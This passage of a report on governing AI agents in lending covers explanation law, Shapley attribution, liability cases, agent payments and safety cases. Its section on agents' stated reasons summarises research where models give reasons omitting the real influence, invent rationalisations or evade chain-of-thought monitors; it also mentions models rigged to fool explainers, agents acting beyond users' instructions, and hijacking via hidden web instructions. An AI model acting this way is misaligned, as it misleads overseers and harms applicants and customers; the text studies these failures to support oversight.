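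The seven updated servers then worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw unusual positions building up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

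Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold shares it did not own) about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

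The losses nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The error also affected other investors, because Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. When Knight had earlier reviewed its controls, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

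The lender could make the same mistakes with an agent. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the current data feeds and payment software. Staff should be able to cut off payments first and look for the cause afterwards.

### What supervisors asked in October 2026

US supervisors were asking banks about these controls before the OCC published its framework. Khaleej Times reports that, besides the questions about limits, monitoring and audits described earlier, supervisors asked what prevents agents from exceeding their authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut down an autonomous system. They also asked about Chinese-developed models and the use of agents in cyber defence. They questioned banks of all sizes, but were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

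The invented lender could answer with test results.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What prevents the agent from exceeding its authority? | The payment connection rejected every test payment above $50,000 |
| Do people take part in key decisions? | Loan officers' time per case and the share of planted errors they caught |
| Can the bank shut the agent down? | The time from alarm to last payment in a weekend rehearsal |

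Supervisors in the euro zone were also asking whether banks could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One person familiar with their thinking said significant gaps remained at some firms.

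## Explaining a decision and answering for it

A florist may want to know why the lender refused her a loan. If the refusal was a mistake, or if the agent paid a thief, somebody may also want compensation. The lender needs to be able to find the true reasons for a decision and to know in advance who will be responsible for it.

### The reasons a lender owes an applicant

US law requires lenders to explain refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans as well as consumer loans, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send an "adverse action notice". If the business has revenue of $1 million a year or less, the notice must give the reasons or explain how to ask for them. A larger business can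 request the reasons in writing.

The reasons a lender gives must be specific, and they must be the main ones. Saying "your score was too low" or citing internal policy is not enough. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can say "insufficient cash reserves" without saying how much cash would have been sufficient.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse giving vague reasons. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it told them not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. The CFPB has since withdrawn both documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The regulation itself still requires specific reasons.

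A CFPB rule removing liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) for neutral practices with unequal effects took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed. CFPB supervisors now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders still face risks because state laws on unequal effects and the Fair Housing Act have not changed, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) reports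 that lenders must still send notices as before.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights cover individuals, including a florist who trades under her own name, but not limited companies.

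Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened these rights. In the first, in December 2023, the German credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by buying its score from a bureau and following it almost every time.

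In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to disclose it to the court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

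Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

| Law | Who can use it | What the firm owes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Any applicant for credit, including a business | The specific main reasons | In force, without the advice on algorithms |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person affected by an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic | In force |
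| GDPR, Article 22 | A person affected by an automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest | In force; the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no effect on credit before 2 December 2027 |

The last entry is uncertain because the law that postponed the high-risk duties did not explicitly mention Article 86. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until that date.

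### Dividing a score among its causes

To name the main reasons, the lender has to work out how much each input contributed to the score. Many firms use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to statistical models under the name SHAP.

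Suppose the scoring model uses only income, cash and years in business, and the lender refuses any business with a predicted risk above 10%. A typical approved business has a risk of 4%. A florist with a low income, little cash and a short history has a risk of 16%, so the method divides the difference of 12 percentage points among the three inputs. It starts with the typical business and substitutes the florist's figures in every possible combination.

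| The florist's figures used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Income | 7% |
| Cash | 6% |
| Years | 5% |
| Income and cash | 15% |
| Income and years | 8% |
| Cash and years | 7% |
| All three | 16% |

An input's contribution depends on when it enters. Low income adds 3 points if it enters first, but 9 if it enters after low cash, because the model assigns extra risk to the combination. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six orders in which the inputs can enter.

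| Order | Income | Cash | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, cash, years | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Income, years, cash | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Cash, income, years | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Cash, years, income | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Years, income, cash | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Years, cash, income | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The averages add up to the 12 points, which makes the method attractive. The notice would list low income first and low cash second. A model with 20 inputs has over a million combinations, so the software usually samples them or uses a shortcut for that type of model.

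The florist can't tell from these values what to change. The first table shows that with a typical amount of cash, her risk would have been 8% and the lender would have approved her. A typical income would also have been enough. But subtracting the 5 points for cash from 16% leaves 11%, so she might wrongly conclude that more cash alone would not have been enough. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, as the EU court suggested, would be more useful to her.

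### Why methods disagree

A simpler method resets one of the florist's figures at a time to its typical value and records how far the risk falls. It gives 9 points for income, 8 for cash and 1 for years, which add up to 18 although there are only 12 to explain. It ranks the inputs in the same order as the Shapley values here, but explanation methods often disagree even on the ranking. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on several datasets, including one on German credit applicants. They found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and most of the 25 practitioners they interviewed had encountered the problem in their own work.

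The choice of comparison can change the main reason even if the method stays the same. Regulation B's official commentary accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Businesses that only just passed may have low incomes but plenty of cash. Compared with them, at a risk of 8%, the florist's values might be 2 for income, 5 for cash and 1 for years, which would make low cash the main reason. Both answers correctly describe the same model, so the lender should choose its comparison in advance and record it, to prevent staff from picking whichever reason looks least awkward.

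Related inputs cause another difficulty. If florists have lower incomes than other businesses, some versions of the Shapley method attribute part of a refusal to the applicant's trade, even if the model never uses it. Those versions can help a researcher understand the data, but they are unsuitable for a notice that has to state what the lender considered.

A dishonest builder can also fool the explanation software. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real applicants but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked artificial, so the explanations showed the harmless rule. An examiner who relies on a supplier's explanations should also send the system matched applications that look real.

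The lender can test its notices in a similar way. It could take 500 refused applications, replace the figure named as the main reason with a typical one, and count how many become approvals. If only 100 do, the stated reason alone did not decide most of the refusals. The notices could still be right where a business fell short on several measures, so someone should read a sample before changing the method.

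But a Shapley value can explain only the scoring model. If the agent reads an income of $90,000 as $9,000, "low income" accurately explains the score even though the business's income is not low. The lender should therefore include in the notice the income figure it used, because the applicant can recognise a missing zero more easily than anyone at the lender.

### Whether the agent's stated reasons are true

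The agent can also write its own reasons in fluent English, with references to the documents. Recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasons for a refusal could be copied from this chain, but it may not show what led to the decision. Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change.

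In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for choosing it. Across several such tests, the researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

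Later models did better but still left out much of what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked ordinary questions without hints, such as whether one place was further south than another, and then whether the second was further south than the first. Some models answered yes to both and invented reasons to match. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

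How far the lender can trust a model's written reasoning depends partly on how hard the task is. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but has to write out its working if it cannot solve the problem otherwise. When the researchers made the hints complicated, the models' written reasoning showed how they had used the hints. The lender can therefore put more trust in a written calculation of yearly income from 12 bank statements than in a sentence explaining why a business "appears weak".

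All these models are now old, and a newer agent's stated reasons may be more or less faithful, so the lender should run the same kind of test itself. It could add a line to 300 approved applications stating that a colleague expects a refusal. If 30 decisions change and the agent mentions the line in six of them, its written reasons for the other 24 left out the cause. The lender should also run the unaltered applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance.

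A safer approach is to leave the agent less to explain. The lender could allow it to refuse applications only on listed grounds, such as "income below the minimum", and have an ordinary program check the stated ground against the application before the notice goes out. This would prevent reasons that are false about the business, but it would not show that the stated ground decided the case. The agent could reject a business for another reason and then choose a listed ground that also applies.

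### Firms and suppliers in court

A person harmed by a decision usually turns first to the firm that made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after his trip, although another page on the same website gave the correct rule. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer need not check one part of it against another. It awarded him C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but few have doubted its point that a chatbot is part of the company.

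States can also take action against a lender over unequal effects, even when federal supervisors do not. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that its scoring model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested for this. She also alleged that some of its denial notices gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement is not a court finding that these claims were true.

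Suppliers are harder to hold responsible, because they have no contract with the person affected. *Mobley v. Workday* may change this. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and makes no hiring decisions, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be the employers' legal "agent", meaning that it acts on their behalf.

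In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss most of the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she dismissed only a limited claim about Asian American applicants. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that applicants outside California can rely on California law because they allege that the screening decisions came from Workday's operations there. People over 40 who had applied through the platform since September 2020 had until March 2026 to join the age claim, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

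Workday denies the allegations, and no court has yet decided whether its software discriminated. If Mobley wins, a lender's supplier could face similar claims, because Regulation B treats anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions as a creditor. The lender would also remain liable.

Such disputes are becoming more common. American Banker cites a report by the insurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is so large partly because very few people used generative AI in 2021.

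### When a customer's agent makes the payment

Banks now also receive payments from agents they did not choose. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that large US banks were finding activity by personal AI agents whose owners had given them a password. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cited sources at several banks who claimed that some agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. It is unclear how often this happens. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by such agents to move clients' money, which is few for a company of its size.

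National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Schwab and Citigroup refuse to let outside agents log in as the customer. Wells Fargo permits it at the customer's own risk, and its new terms treat every payment by the agent as authorised. The banks point out that an agent with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer and leaves no separate record. They also have a financial interest in limiting agents, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year by moving savings to accounts with higher interest.

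Who loses when a customer's agent buys the wrong thing depends on how it paid.

| Payment | US rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a personal account | Regulation E | The customer, unless she had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission |
| Credit card | Regulation Z | Often the shop, if she did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed |
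| Transfer from a business account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The business, if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

The Regulation E rule predates AI agents. According to CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lets another person use her card is fully liable if that person, "such as a family member or co-worker", exceeds the permission. A "person" can be a company but not a program, so a bank could argue that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent. If she runs the agent on her own computer, there may be no other person, and the payment could count as her own. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes this part of the law as largely settled in the banks' favour. In *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, however, Hill (2026) reports other lawyers saying that such payments could test the limits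 of consumer protection law.

The customer has a better case if a thief takes over the agent, for example through instructions hidden on a web page. She never gave the thief permission, and a transfer by someone who got access through fraud counts as unauthorised. She would usually lose at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card for such payments, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. Yet TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that some banks' terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings do not automatically override federal law, and the law on electronic transfers forbids contracts that waive a consumer's rights.

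The law is least clear on whether the user or the company that provides the agent should bear a loss. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every limit the traveller set, but with only one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags again. The traveller never ruled this out because nobody would think to. In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026), but this is not yet a rule. The United Kingdom has no specific guidance on liability either, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*.

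The invented lender falls under the last row of the table. If its agent uses valid credentials to send $20,000 to a thief, and the bank followed the agreed procedure, the lender cannot expect the bank to refund the money.

### Product liability and contracts with suppliers

New EU rules on defective products are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software, including AI, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

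These rules will help very few people who lose money through an economic decision. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. They do not cover purely financial loss, such as the profit a florist misses when a lender refuses her a loan, or discrimination on its own. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault, but announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

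A lender that wants its supplier to share the loss has to arrange this by contract. Mayer Brown advises banks to write a statement of the agent's purpose into the contract. The supplier would have to report every action outside that purpose, even if the bank could claim compensation only for serious ones. The firm also advises requiring a formal change procedure before the agent gets any new access or power.

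Such a promise is worth only as much as the supplier has agreed to pay. The lender spends $20,000 a month on its agent, so if the contract limited the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the lender could recover at most $240,000 of the $4 million it would lose in a bad month.

### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

A dispute often depends on what each side can prove, whoever is liable in principle. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that in many disputes over agents, the financial question will be inseparable from the question of evidence. A login used to be adequate evidence of who had acted and what they wanted. With agents, according to Mondaq's *The Identity Problem*, a firm has to establish separately which program acted, what it had permission to do, and whether the person intended the result.

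Payment companies are building records to explain and account for purchases made by AI agents. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* lists the agent's permissions, its activity log, "intent mandates", which record what the user asked for, and "cart mandates", which record what the agent was about to buy. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction and keep such records. The records are useful only if the firm can link them to a specific payment and show that nobody has altered them.

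The lender needs similar records for each loan.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The documents as they arrived | Did the applicant supply false information? |
| The figures that the agent passed to the scoring model | Did the agent misread them? |
| The versions of both language models, their instructions, the scoring model and the approval threshold | Which system made the decision? |
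| The agent's permissions at that moment | Was it allowed to act? |
| The result and time of each check | Did a safeguard fail, or did nobody wait for it? |
| What the loan officer saw, and for how long | Could she have noticed the mistake? |
| The payment instruction and the bank's confirmation | Where did the money go? |
| The reasons sent to the applicant, and the method behind them | Were the reasons true? |

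The lender has to save these at the time of the decision, because it may not be able to produce them later. Running the application again could give a different answer by chance, and the supplier may have retired that version of the model. The lender should also save the agent's written reasoning, though it doesn't prove why the agent made the decision.

Regulation B requires a lender to keep most small-business applications for 12 months, but an applicant has five years to sue. A lender that deletes its files after a year may be unable to defend a good decision if the applicant sues later. If each application takes five megabytes, 10,000 applications a month add up to three terabytes over five years, which costs little to store. But the files contain sensitive financial information, so the lender also has to protect them and delete them when the retention period ends.

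### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does, even if its records are perfect. Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that we hold people responsible for an action only if they could control it and foresee its consequences. The makers and users of a learning machine can't fully predict its behaviour, so in his view it would be unjust to blame them. Since the machine can't bear blame either, he concludes that nobody is responsible, although a person in the machine's place would have been.

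Many people reply that the law can hold the deploying firm liable. An employer pays for its employees' mistakes at work even if it chose and trained them well. The firm profits from the agent, decides how much to test it, and can buy insurance. Liability also gives the firm a reason to prevent mistakes. The tribunal in Moffatt's case awarded him money without relying on a theory of machine responsibility.

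The responsibility gap in lending is also smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. Nobody at the lender can predict which applications the agent will misread, but the tests show that it will misread about 200 a month. Managers who know this rate and choose the safeguards can deserve blame for accepting too many errors, much as factory managers can for accepting too many faulty products.

But liability does not settle everything. The refused florist may lose $5,000, less than a lawsuit costs, and she may never learn that the agent misread her income. Even if the lender's insurer pays her, the payment does not establish who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to those it affected, who answers to the public, or who will make sure that it does not happen again. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats these as separate things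 that people want from a responsible person.

The firm may also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the human closest to it, who had little control. The loan officer is in this position when a manager expects her to catch errors in a minute and a half per case. An agreement that names her as the responsible reviewer would be unfair and would not make the loans safer, so responsibility should go to whoever can change the agent's limits, the staffing or the decision to use the agent.

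### A safety case with names in it

One way to assign this responsibility in advance is to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace and car companies also use it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their safety policies.

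The lender's main claim could be that losses to the lender and its customers will stay within the board's limits. The lender would divide this claim into smaller ones and put one person's name beside each.

| Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong account on fewer than 4 loans in 10,000 | 7,500 test payments without a failure | Head of payments |
| The two checks let through no more than five wrong payouts a month | 1,000 planted errors, of which both checks missed 20 | Head of validation |
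| A fault that approves everything stops within three hours | A rehearsal over a weekend | Operations manager |
| Refused applicants receive the reasons that decided their cases | 500 refusals, tested again without the stated reason | Compliance officer |

Evidence needs an argument to connect it to the claim. The 7,500 test payments support the first claim only if the tests resemble real loans and the supplier has not changed the model since. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without such an argument.

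Writing out the argument can also show that a claim is too strong. The test in the second row only supports a limit of six wrong payouts a month, so the head of validation cannot honestly sign a claim of "no more than five". She could test more errors, improve the checks, or ask the board to accept six. If she did not have to sign the claim, the board might never learn that a sixth wrong payout was possible. The claim's owner also needs the power to act on what she finds, or she will be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

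Critics object that a firm can write a convincing document about a dangerous system. Engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as a formality. A lender that has already announced its new agent would be tempted to do the same.

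Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that arguing for a conclusion harms people's judgment, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have examined risk cases and rejected them. The rejected risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

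Their own main criticism is that many safety cases for AI start too late, arguing that a finished system is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. In aerospace, test flights are only a small part of the argument, which rests mostly on decisions that engineers made throughout the design. By that standard, the lender should start its safety case when it first considers an agent and revise it with every new version. The case would then include the decisions to put spending limits in the payment connection and to check incomes against bank records, and name the people who made them.
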